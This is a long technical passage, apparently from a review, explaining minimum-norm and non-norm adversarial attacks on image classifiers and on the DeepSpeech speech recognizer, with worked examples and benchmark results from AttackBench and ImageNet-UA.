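Their chart shows these distances without exact values, but Chen and colleagues had already published figures from nearly the same experiment. After they retrained a network on 9,000 adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attack's average L2 distance rose 25%, from 1.97 to 2.47, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

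Retraining of this kind is a weak defence because the examples come from the old network, and a small change to the network can be enough to classify them correctly. In the two-value classifier, the stored example, (0.42, 0.66), lies exactly on the boundary. If retraining changes the constant in 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.9 from 3.9 to 4.0, the classifier gives this example the correct label, A, with a margin of 0.1. But the distance to the nearest error has only grown from 0.20 to 0.22, and a new attack finds it as easily as before.

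Adversarial training in the stronger sense attacks the current network at every training step. It would find the new error at 0.22, train on it and attack again, pushing the boundary away for as long as the network can still fit the data. This is practical only if the attack is fast. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack already takes too many iterations to use in training. The ADMM L2 attack takes 90,000 steps per example, so each pass through the training data would need roughly 90,000 times the usual computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how ADMM would fare against a network trained on fresh attacks, and the 2019 paper has no tests on defended networks.

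### Has anyone else repeated the comparison?

The same group ran the 2019 experiments using its revised algorithm, so they are not an independent check. The paper doesn't list ADMM's step counts, so readers can't tell whether the new version required less computation.

No outside group appears to have rerun the comparison. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) introduced another attack for all four norms, and its review of earlier white-box attacks discusses Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD but not ADMM. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated augmented Lagrangian methods for generating adversarial examples, although ADMM is one of these methods.

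Rony and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how much computation the ADMM attacks need. They found that a standard augmented Lagrangian attack was not competitive because it solves a whole inner problem before each update of the multipliers, while typical attacks finish in a few hundred steps. The ADMM attacks have the same nested structure, but the finding may not fully apply to them because their multipliers enforce agreement between two copies of the image, while Rony and colleagues' multipliers enforce misclassification.

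## Which later attacks find small perturbations with fewer queries?

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack is slow because it starts a new run of up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values of the penalty weight c. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. If each pass counts as one query, the attack can use up to 180,000 queries on a single image.

The best weight, c, varies so much between images that a better first guess would not help much. In the MNIST tests of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a ratio of about 65,000, and networks trained to resist attacks often needed larger values. Later attacks avoid the repeated runs either by dropping c and controlling the size of the perturbation directly, or by keeping a weight and correcting it during the attack.

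### Controlling the length

In each step, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) moves the perturbation a set distance in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss fastest, then rescales it to a chosen length ε. It shrinks ε by 5% if the current image already fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise.

DDN sets the perturbation's length separately from the loss, so cross-entropy can't lengthen the perturbation just to gain confidence, as it can in the Carlini and Wagner objective. DDN also scales every gradient to length 1, so a very small gradient doesn't slow it down, though a gradient that rounds to zero would still leave it without a direction.

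On the two-value classifier, ε starts at 1, grows once because the unaltered input fails, and then shrinks with every success. It reaches 0.2034 at step 33, and the next value, 0.193, fails. ε then alternates between growing and shrinking. Since 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975, each pair of steps lowers it slightly. At step 45 the attack succeeds with a length of 0.2004, almost exactly the minimum.

The table compares DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 images per dataset, without a chosen target class. The short version of Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a fixed c, tuned for each dataset. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

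| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Mean L2 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full | 54,007 | 1.396 | 857 s |
| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 100 | 1.592 (99.4%) | 1.7 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full | 36,009 | 0.154 | 1,793 s |
| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 91 | 0.173 (99.8%) | 4.6 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35.5 hours |
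| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 48 | 0.986 | 287 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 0.383 (99.6%) | 594 s |

On MNIST, the full Carlini and Wagner attack still found smaller perturbations than DDN, even when DDN ran for 1,000 steps. DDN came within 5% with about 1/540 of the work. Short runs hurt the Carlini and Wagner attack most when the target class was hard. With 100 steps and the hardest target class on MNIST, it succeeded on only 31.7% of images, while DDN succeeded on all of them.

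The ImageNet result is less clear. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean of 0.32 for their untargeted attack on the same type of network, well below the 0.469 in the DDN comparison. They had measured DeepFool at 0.91, but it averaged 0.380 there with only 41 gradients per image and failed on 1.5% of the images. The two sets of tests used different images and code, so it is hard to say how much of DDN's lead on ImageNet comes from the algorithm. On the other hand, DDN rounded its images to whole pixel values at every step, which makes very small perturbations harder to find, and the paper describes no such rounding for the other attacks.

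DDN is also fast enough to use in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on freshly generated DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a well-known robust network. The L2 test favoured the DDN-trained network because the other had been trained against L∞ attacks.

### One rule for four norms

DDN works only with L2. It rescales every perturbation to exactly ε, which leaves the search little room to explore under sparse norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which treats ε as an upper limit instead and works with L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

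For an untargeted attack, let L be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so the attack has succeeded when L is negative. FMN starts at δ = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Update the radius ε:
   - If no step has succeeded yet, set ε to ‖δ‖ + L/‖g‖\*, an estimate of the distance to the boundary.
   - If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
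   - If the current image succeeds, store δ if it is the smallest so far. Then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set it to the smallest successful norm if that is lower.
3. Move δ a distance α in the direction −g, measured in L2.
4. Project δ onto the set of perturbations with norm at most ε.
5. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

After K steps, the attack returns the smallest successful δ. Both α and γ shrink during the run. For γ, the value at step k is

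γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

This keeps γ near its starting value γ₀ at first, then lowers it smoothly to γ_K, so ε oscillates less and less around the boundary.

The norm ‖g‖\* in step 2 is the divisor from the earlier formula for linear classifiers, with the gradient in place of the weights. The first estimate of ε for the two-value classifier is therefore already correct, at 1/5 for L2, 1/7 for L∞ and 1/4 for L1.

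FMN passes the universality test on that classifier. With a tie counted as success, it reaches (0.12, 0.16) under L2 and (1/7, 1/7) under L∞ in the first step if α is large enough. Under L1 with α = 1, the first projection gives (0.025, 0.225), which narrowly fails. The second gives (0, 0.256), and ε then approaches 0.25. Under L0, the projection keeps only the ε largest changes. When ε allows one change, it keeps the change to the second value, and the attack succeeds.

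FMN changes only the projection and the distance estimate for each norm. Under L0, it still chooses pixels greedily. In the earlier three-pixel example, FMN, like Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, would miss the black pixel that is enough on its own because the two bright pixels have larger weights.

Pintor and colleagues counted the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final L2 distance. On an undefended MNIST network, FMN needed 16 and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 110. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, FMN needed 94 and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 799, and FMN's median distance was 1.23, compared with 4.22 for Carlini and Wagner's. These counts include only forward passes, and adding backward passes, as is usual, would roughly double them.

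They also leave out tuning. For each image, the experimenters kept the best of 12 FMN runs with different settings or starting points, and they gave the rival attacks 10 to 16 runs. With one setting for all images, the median number of pixels that FMN changed on the same robust network rose from 9 to 33. The median for the Brendel and Bethge attack, a leading rival that follows the decision boundary, rose from 8 to 152, so FMN was still sensitive to its settings, but much less so. *HO-FMN* (2024) later treated the choice of those settings as an optimisation problem.

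At an L2 distance of 0.5, FMN also lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN from the claimed 67.9% to 65.5% on a subset of the test images.

### Correcting the weight during the run

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony, Granger and colleagues, keeps a penalty weight but updates it throughout a single run. It raises the weight while the attack is failing and lowers it when the attack succeeds by more than it needs to.

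A simplified version shows why this works. On the two-value classifier, the gradient always points along (3, 4), so it is enough to track the perturbation's length, ℓ. A perturbation of length ℓ closes 5ℓ of the gap. Starting from zero for both ℓ and the weight μ, each round makes two updates:

ℓ ← ℓ − 0.25(2ℓ − 5μ)

μ ← μ + 0.02(1 − 5ℓ)

The first is a gradient step on ℓ² + μ(1 − 5ℓ), and the second raises μ in proportion to the remaining gap. After five rounds, ℓ is 0.125 and μ is 0.070. The attack first succeeds in round 12, at a length of 0.2012, and by round 20 ℓ and μ have practically reached their correct values, 0.2 and 0.08. The original attack would have needed several complete runs to find the same weight.

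ALMA adds an extra penalty for failing and smooths changes in the weight, because a neural network responds much less predictably than this classifier. It supports the L1 and L2 norms.

Matyasko and Chau's attacks, PDGD and PDPGD, follow the same principle. PDGD is for L2 and alternates gradient steps on the perturbation with updates to the weight. PDPGD replaces the gradient of the norm with a proximal step, which extends the method to all four norms. Like the ADMM framework, it uses a different step for each norm, but it needs only one gradient of the network per round.

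PDPGD is weakest on L0, where its standard proximal step is the same all-or-nothing rule that could trap the ADMM loop in a cycle. When Scionis and colleagues used PDPGD for L0 attacks, they replaced this step with the proximal step of a smoother penalty.

### A smooth version of L0

σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives L0 a usable gradient. It replaces the count of changed values with

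Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number. Each term is zero for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.2 counts as 0.98 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The L2 answer on the two-value classifier, (0.12, 0.16), scores about 1.90, while (0, 0.25) scores 0.98, so the measure correctly favours changing one value.

The smooth count alone never makes a small change exactly zero, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold after a success and lowers it after a failure. DDN applies the same feedback to the length of the perturbation.

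### Scoring attacks against the best known result

Each of these attacks looked good in its inventors' own experiments, but those experiments used different networks, settings and budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) was designed to compare them on equal terms. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The count treats each norm separately, so a library's L1 and L2 versions of an attack are two implementations.

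The experimenters ran each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended and some robust. Each attack aimed for any wrong class and had at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around each network counted the passes and stored the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, the experimenters searched over ε within the same 2,000 queries.

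The score starts from the attack frontier, which keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frontier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Let ε₀ be the distance at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, here 0.4. Each attack has a robustness curve, and the area under it up to ε₀ is

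area = ∫₀^ε₀ ρ(ε) dε

A smaller area means a stronger attack. For a finite set of images, the area is the mean distance after capping each distance at ε₀. It is 0.25 for A, 0.275 for B and 0.225 for the frontier.

The optimality score compares each attack with the frontier:

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − attack's area) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − frontier's area)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, which is 1. Attack A scores (0.4 − 0.25)/(0.4 − 0.225), or 86%, and B scores 71%. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores zero. The global score is the average over networks.

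Ranking by optimality can give a different order from ranking by mean distance. B has the lower mean, 0.275 against 0.3, but A ranks higher on optimality because its poor result on image 4 counts only up to 0.4, the same as a complete failure would.

Scores also depend on the other attacks in the pool. If a third attack found an error at 0.3 for image 4, A's score would fall to 75% and B's to 50%. If every attack in the pool missed the same nearby errors, the best of them could still score close to 100%.

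### Where the attacks rank

The table lists the three best attacks for each norm, with their global optimality scores as percentages. APGD is a projected-gradient attack that adjusts its step size, and APGDt runs it against several target classes. BIM is the basic iterative gradient method, and VFGA is a fast L0 attack.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
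| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, APGDt 94.8 |
| L2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, APGDt 92.2 | DDN 98.6, APGDt 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| L∞ | APGDt 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | APGDt 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

σ-zero has by far the clearest lead. Under L2 and L∞ the top attacks are so close that the order means little, and even BIM, which dates from 2016, does well once it can search for its own budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, single out σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently strong. For PDPGD that depends on the norm, since it scored only 39.3% under L0 on CIFAR-10.

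Members of the AttackBench team had invented σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two of them maintain AdvLib, the library used for many of the best results. However, other researchers' attacks performed best under L1 and L∞, and anyone can check the comparison using the public code.

The best version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack averaged 82% across the five CIFAR-10 networks, ranking about 15th of the 42 L2 implementations. The worst averaged 65%, still above the bottom five. The best version scored 96% on the undefended network, close to DDN's 98%, but only 58% on a network with a certified defence, where DDN scored 89%. Under L∞, two library versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack were among the five worst, and the lower one scored 62.5%. Their L0 attack was not among the six that the study tested.

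For these rankings, Cinà and colleagues had to fit the Carlini and Wagner attack's search over c into 2,000 queries, about 1/90 of what the full version may use. The DDN experiments on MNIST suggest that the attack would rank higher with a larger query budget.

EAD did better in its own norm, L1. The version in the Foolbox library ranked fifth on both datasets, scoring 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet, where it used only about 600 queries. The version in the ART library scored 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and was among the five worst.

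Nearly all the top attacks make the step size independent of the gradient's size, either by normalising the gradient or by using a projection. They also reduce their steps during the run, and few use Adam. An attack with normalised or projected steps doesn't need new settings for a network with larger logits, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack needs a new c.

### The same attack in different libraries

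APGD had the same problem as EAD. Under L1, it scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' code and 25.6% in ART, mainly because ART by default started the attack from five random points instead of one. This used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller perturbation budgets. With unlimited queries, the extra starts could have helped.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under L2 while the original code scored 36.2%. The original used cross-entropy, and AdvLib used a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. Some versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack computed the gradients of two logits separately and subtracted them, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

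Other problems were plain programming errors. Cinà and colleagues say they found five and describe three:

- The original Brendel and Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has an adversarial starting point.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can look up a class that doesn't exist and stop.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash in the L0 projection.

The benchmark itself has inconsistencies. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650. More seriously, its detailed results list a score of 66.2% for TorchAttacks' L2 version of APGD on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. The same row shows one forward pass, no backward passes and a success rate of 5.2%, which is only the share of images the network misclassifies without any attack. That attack should score zero under the formula. If the fault lies in how the benchmark scores failed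 attacks, it hardly affects the leaders, because they succeed on nearly every image. It could, however, make some weak implementations look better than they are.

According to its website, the AttackBench ranking will grow as researchers submit new attacks. In August 2025, it still covered 20 attacks and nine networks, as in the paper.

### Which descendants remain in use

A newer pool from Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) contains PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin, a minimum-norm version of APGD. When they combined attacks under a limited budget, their selection procedure gave DDN no queries, even though it had led the AttackBench ranking for L2. An attack that does well alone may add little to a group if the others already find the same errors.

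Neither the 2017 attack nor EAD is in that pool. The ADMM attacks are in neither that pool nor AttackBench, so their strength relative to the faster attacks has not been measured. With its published settings, the ADMM L2 attack could not finish even one round under AttackBench's rules, because a round takes 18,000 queries, nine times the limit for the whole attack.

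## Can the method produce changes that no norm describes?

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical white stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 black pixels white on one side and 20 white pixels black on the other. A person would hardly notice, but the shift has an L2 length of √40, or about 6.3, and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average L2 length of only 1.76 to turn an MNIST digit into another digit chosen at random. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.226 also gives an L2 length of about 6.3, but would cover the image in visible grey noise.

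Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use the one-pixel shift to argue that L2 is a poor measure of similarity. Their attack keeps Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, f, but changes how it measures distance and how it alters the image. Other researchers have made similar changes for colours, groups of pixels and sound.

### Moving pixels

The spatial attack of Xiao and colleagues, called stAdv, gives each pixel i of the new image a displacement dᵢ, a pair of numbers that fixes where in the original image to read that pixel's value. The point usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four pixels q around it:

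x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|)

Here (u, v) is the point to read from, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of pixel q. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the displacement moves a quarter of the way towards a neighbour of brightness 0.8, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The attack then searches for the displacements that solve:

minimise f(x′) + λ Σ ‖d_p − d_q‖₂

The sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q, and the weight λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty measures how unevenly the image moves, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts together, however far, and high when neighbouring pixels move in different directions.

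In the example with brightnesses 0.2 and 0.8, the new value changes by 0.6 per pixel of displacement, the difference between the neighbours. Moving pixels within an area of uniform brightness changes nothing, which probably explains why Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects.

On undefended networks, stAdv reached its target at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and 98.8% on CIFAR-10. To test whether people notice the changes, the experimenters showed 93 participants an original and an altered photograph side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 trials, participants chose the altered one 47% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the stated margin of error is about two percentage points, so participants picked the original slightly more often than chance.

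Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, stAdv succeeded 30% to 49% of the time, while the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 5% to 23% of the time. The training therefore gave limited protection against displacement, but stAdv isn't necessarily the stronger attack, because the other two had to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value and stAdv had no such limit.

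Later spatial attacks keep the displacement field. For example, *STBA* (2024) applies it only to the fine detail in an image and estimates the gradients instead of computing them.

### One colour rule for the whole image

A second way to alter an image is to give all pixels of one colour the same new colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, argue that people tolerate larger changes of this kind because shading and the outlines of objects survive.

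A rule can be as simple as multiplying every value by the same factor. For the two-value classifier, the input (0.3, 0.5) becomes an adversarial example when the factor reaches 3.9/2.9, or about 1.34. An attacker might instead be allowed to brighten the input by at most 20% and then change each value separately by at most 0.06. Brightening gives (0.36, 0.60), and adding 0.06 to each value gives (0.42, 0.66), which lies on the boundary. Neither step is enough alone, because brightening would need a factor of about 1.34 and the separate changes would have to reach 1/7. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two kinds of change makes new images possible for any input that is not too dark.

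Their attack, ReColorAdv, uses a much more flexible rule, h. It places a grid of points g in the space of colours and searches for a new colour for each point. Colours between grid points get a weighted average of the eight nearest results. The objective is:

minimise f(h(x)) + λ Σ ‖(h(g) − g) − (h(g′) − g′)‖₂

such that no colour coordinate of any grid point changes by more than ε

The sum runs over neighbouring grid points g and g′. This is the stAdv penalty applied to colours instead of positions, so similar colours must change in similar ways.

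The attack is less restricted than the phrase "one rule" suggests. The main version has a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points with three coordinates each, or 49,152 numbers to choose, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. Much of the result's naturalness must therefore come from the limits on each colour and the smoothness penalty.

ReColorAdv's success also depends on its colour coordinates. Equal distances in the usual red, green and blue can look very different, whereas distances in CIELUV, which separates brightness from hue, roughly match what people see. The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% with CIELUV and to 5.9% with red, green and blue. Converting images to greyscale did not stop the attack, because it can still change their brightness.

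Laidlaw and Feizi then trained networks against different attacks and tested each network against every attack. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly. The L∞ limit was 8/255, and the spatial attack was stAdv.

| Trained against | No attack | Colour | L∞ | Spatial | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
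| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Spatial | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

L∞ training protected against recolouring better than colour training did, but spatial training helped little against other attacks. Training against the combination gave poor protection against each attack alone.

These accuracies are only upper bounds, like distances under a norm. On another network, trained against colour and L∞ attacks together, the spatial attack alone left 2.7% accuracy and the combination of all three left 4.6%. The combined attack could have matched the spatial one by making no changes to colours or individual pixels, so its search must have missed some errors.

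### Changes confined to groups of pixels

An L0 attack may scatter its few changed pixels across the image. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) introduces StrAttack, which instead favours changes concentrated in a few groups, such as blocks of neighbouring pixels. The standard penalty for this purpose is the group lasso, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the changes within each group G:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + D(δ) + γ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂

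StrAttack uses ADMM, so adding a penalty requires only a new proximal step. For the group penalty, this step shortens each group's change by γ/ρ and removes any change shorter than that.

Suppose γ/ρ is 0.025 and the changes in two groups are (0.30, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01). The first group has length 0.301, so the step shrinks it slightly, to (0.275, 0.018). The second has length 0.022, which is below 0.025, so the step sets both of its changes to zero. The step therefore keeps most of the 0.02 change in the group that also contains a large change, and removes the 0.02 change in the other group. The L1 step would remove the 0.02 change in both groups.

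*Structured Adversarial Attack* reports strongly grouped changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and calls the attack "much stronger than the existing attacks". Whether it is stronger depends on how a grouped change is measured, because penalizing groups generally makes some other norm larger. Researchers are still developing such attacks, as in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

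### Putting words into a recording

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) extended their method from images to audio by attacking DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. They aimed to alter a recording so slightly that it sounds the same, yet make DeepSpeech transcribe it as any phrase the attacker chooses.

The margin loss doesn't apply directly because a phrase has no logit of its own. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, a space and a blank symbol. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many symbol sequences produce the same phrase.

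The attack therefore uses the loss used to train such networks, connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. It is −log of the total probability of all sequences that give the target phrase. Suppose a recording has two frames, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 for "a" and the rest for the blank, written "–". The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all give the text "a", with probabilities of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.28. These add up to 0.88, so the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

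Carlini and Wagner measure the size of the change by its loudness relative to the recording, in decibels:

loudness = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

This is the L∞ norm divided by the recording's peak and put on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the largest change is a tenth of the peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Minimising it directly would cause the same back-and-forth as L∞ does on images, so the attack solves

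minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) such that the loudness is at most τ

and lowers τ after each success until it can find no solution.

Carlini and Wagner tried to turn each of 100 recordings into ten different phrases and succeeded every time. The changes had an average loudness of −31 dB relative to the recording, or about 2.8% of its peak. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. For 95% of the examples, the loudness ranged from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the largest change is about 18% of the peak. Each extra letter in the target phrase increased the loudness of the change by about 0.1 dB.

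CTC loss has the same weakness as cross-entropy on images, because it keeps falling as the model grows more confident in letters that are already right. So in a second stage, Carlini and Wagner fixed the sequence of symbols found in the first and applied a margin loss to each frame, with a separate weight for each. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, about 1.3% of the original audio's peak amplitude. These examples reliably produced the target phrase only under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search, which looks more thoroughly for the most likely phrase, often gave a result close to the target but not identical.

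The signs in the published formulas are worth checking before implementing these attacks. As printed, the speech margin loss falls when the target symbol becomes less likely, and when κ is above zero, the stAdv loss lets the attack stop before the target class has the highest score.

The same method made five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech, with perturbations at −20 dB, and made speech transcribe as silence, with perturbations below −45 dB. But the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) credits a later attack, CommanderSong, with solving this problem, though CommanderSong's inventors had tested it only on music.

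### A distance learned by a neural network

Spatial and colour attacks each allow one kind of change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted to allow any change that people would not notice, so they replaced the norm with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images.

To compute it, one runs both images through the network and records the outputs of its internal layers. At each position in a layer, one scales the list of outputs to length 1, and then divides by the square root of the number of positions so that large layers don't dominate. This gives a long list of numbers, φ(x), for each image. The distance is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists:

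d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) has a fixed budget ε and solves:

minimise f(x′) + λ · max(d(x, x′) − ε, 0)

LPA is untargeted, so f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, here without a cut-off. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows beyond it, like the threshold penalty in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack. LPA also searches for a suitable λ, and a final step brings the image back within the budget if necessary.

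Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPA on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. A network trained against L∞ attacks was 55.7% accurate under those attacks and 0.0% accurate under LPA. A network trained against L2 attacks was 41.0% accurate under L2 attacks and 0.5% accurate under LPA. LPA also fooled the network on nearly every image vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks, and on others vulnerable to neither.

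Training on a faster version of LPA gave broader protection. One network trained this way correctly classified 32.5% of images under every one of five other attacks (L∞, L2, spatial, colour and one that alters JPEG-compressed images), compared with 12.3% for the L2-trained network and 0.5% for the L∞-trained one. However, it was less accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered images (72.6% against 89.1%), and its accuracy was only 2.4% under the full LPA attack.

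### Comparing attacks without a common unit

Researchers can compare two L2 attacks by the length of the perturbations they find, but they can't compare a spatial attack with a colour attack this way because the two limit different quantities.

| Attack | What limits the change | Setting or result |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | uneven displacement of neighbouring pixels | penalty weight 0.05, no fixed limit |
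| ReColorAdv | largest change in a colour coordinate | 0.06 in CIELUV |
| Speech attack | peak loudness relative to the recording | −31 dB on average |
| LPA | LPIPS distance | 0.5 on CIFAR-10 |

These numbers don't show whether a colour change of 0.06 is larger or smaller than an LPIPS distance of 0.5. An evaluator can make any attack look strong by giving it a generous limit, so a fair comparison needs an outside standard.

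Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the images were the same or different. The share of "different" answers measures how visible an attack is at a given limit. Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate. The study tested seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers, which let the researchers choose limits at which the attacks were about equally visible.

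By this standard, norms did better than the one-pixel shift might suggest. When each attack was tested on a network trained against it, L2 did more damage relative to its visibility than the other four older attacks, and only the two attacks based on LPIPS did more than L2.

The study also tested LPIPS. When AlexNet supplied the internal outputs, the average LPIPS distance correlated with visibility at 0.94, and even an untrained network matched visibility better than L2 did. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of attack on one scale. It is weaker evidence about single images, because the correlation compares averages over whole attacks. The visibility figures also depend on viewing conditions, and someone who could study both images for a minute would presumably notice more.

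### Manipulations that a network has not met in training

The ImageNet-UA benchmark measures how well robustness carries over to new manipulations. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, greatly expanded in 2023) provides 19 attacks and uses eight for the main score. Defenders may not train on any of the eight.

Every attack has the form x′ = A(x, δ), where A is a fixed way of altering an image and δ holds its adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each flake in artificial snow. Projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging settings within an L2 or L∞ limit. A norm is still present, but it measures the settings instead of the pixels. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, each at a medium strength ε_A:

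UA2 = (1/8) Σ_A accuracy(A, ε_A)

The search makes the attacks much more damaging. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, classified 55.2% of images correctly when the settings were random and 1.6% after optimisation. The next table compares its accuracy with that of two copies trained to resist norm attacks.

| Test | What it does | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
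| No attack | – | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| L∞, 4/255 | changes pixels separately | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| JPEG | changes the compressed form of the image | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | smoothed version of stAdv | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | overlays rings like wood grain | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
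| Pixel | makes blocks of the image coarser | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | overlays patterned noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **UA2** | average of the last eight | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** |

Training against norm-bounded attacks helped somewhat, but the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 38.9% under the attack used in its training to an average of 10.0% under the new attacks. Neither kind of training made much difference against Kaleidoscope and Gabor.

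Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the better starting point. For these two networks, its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2.

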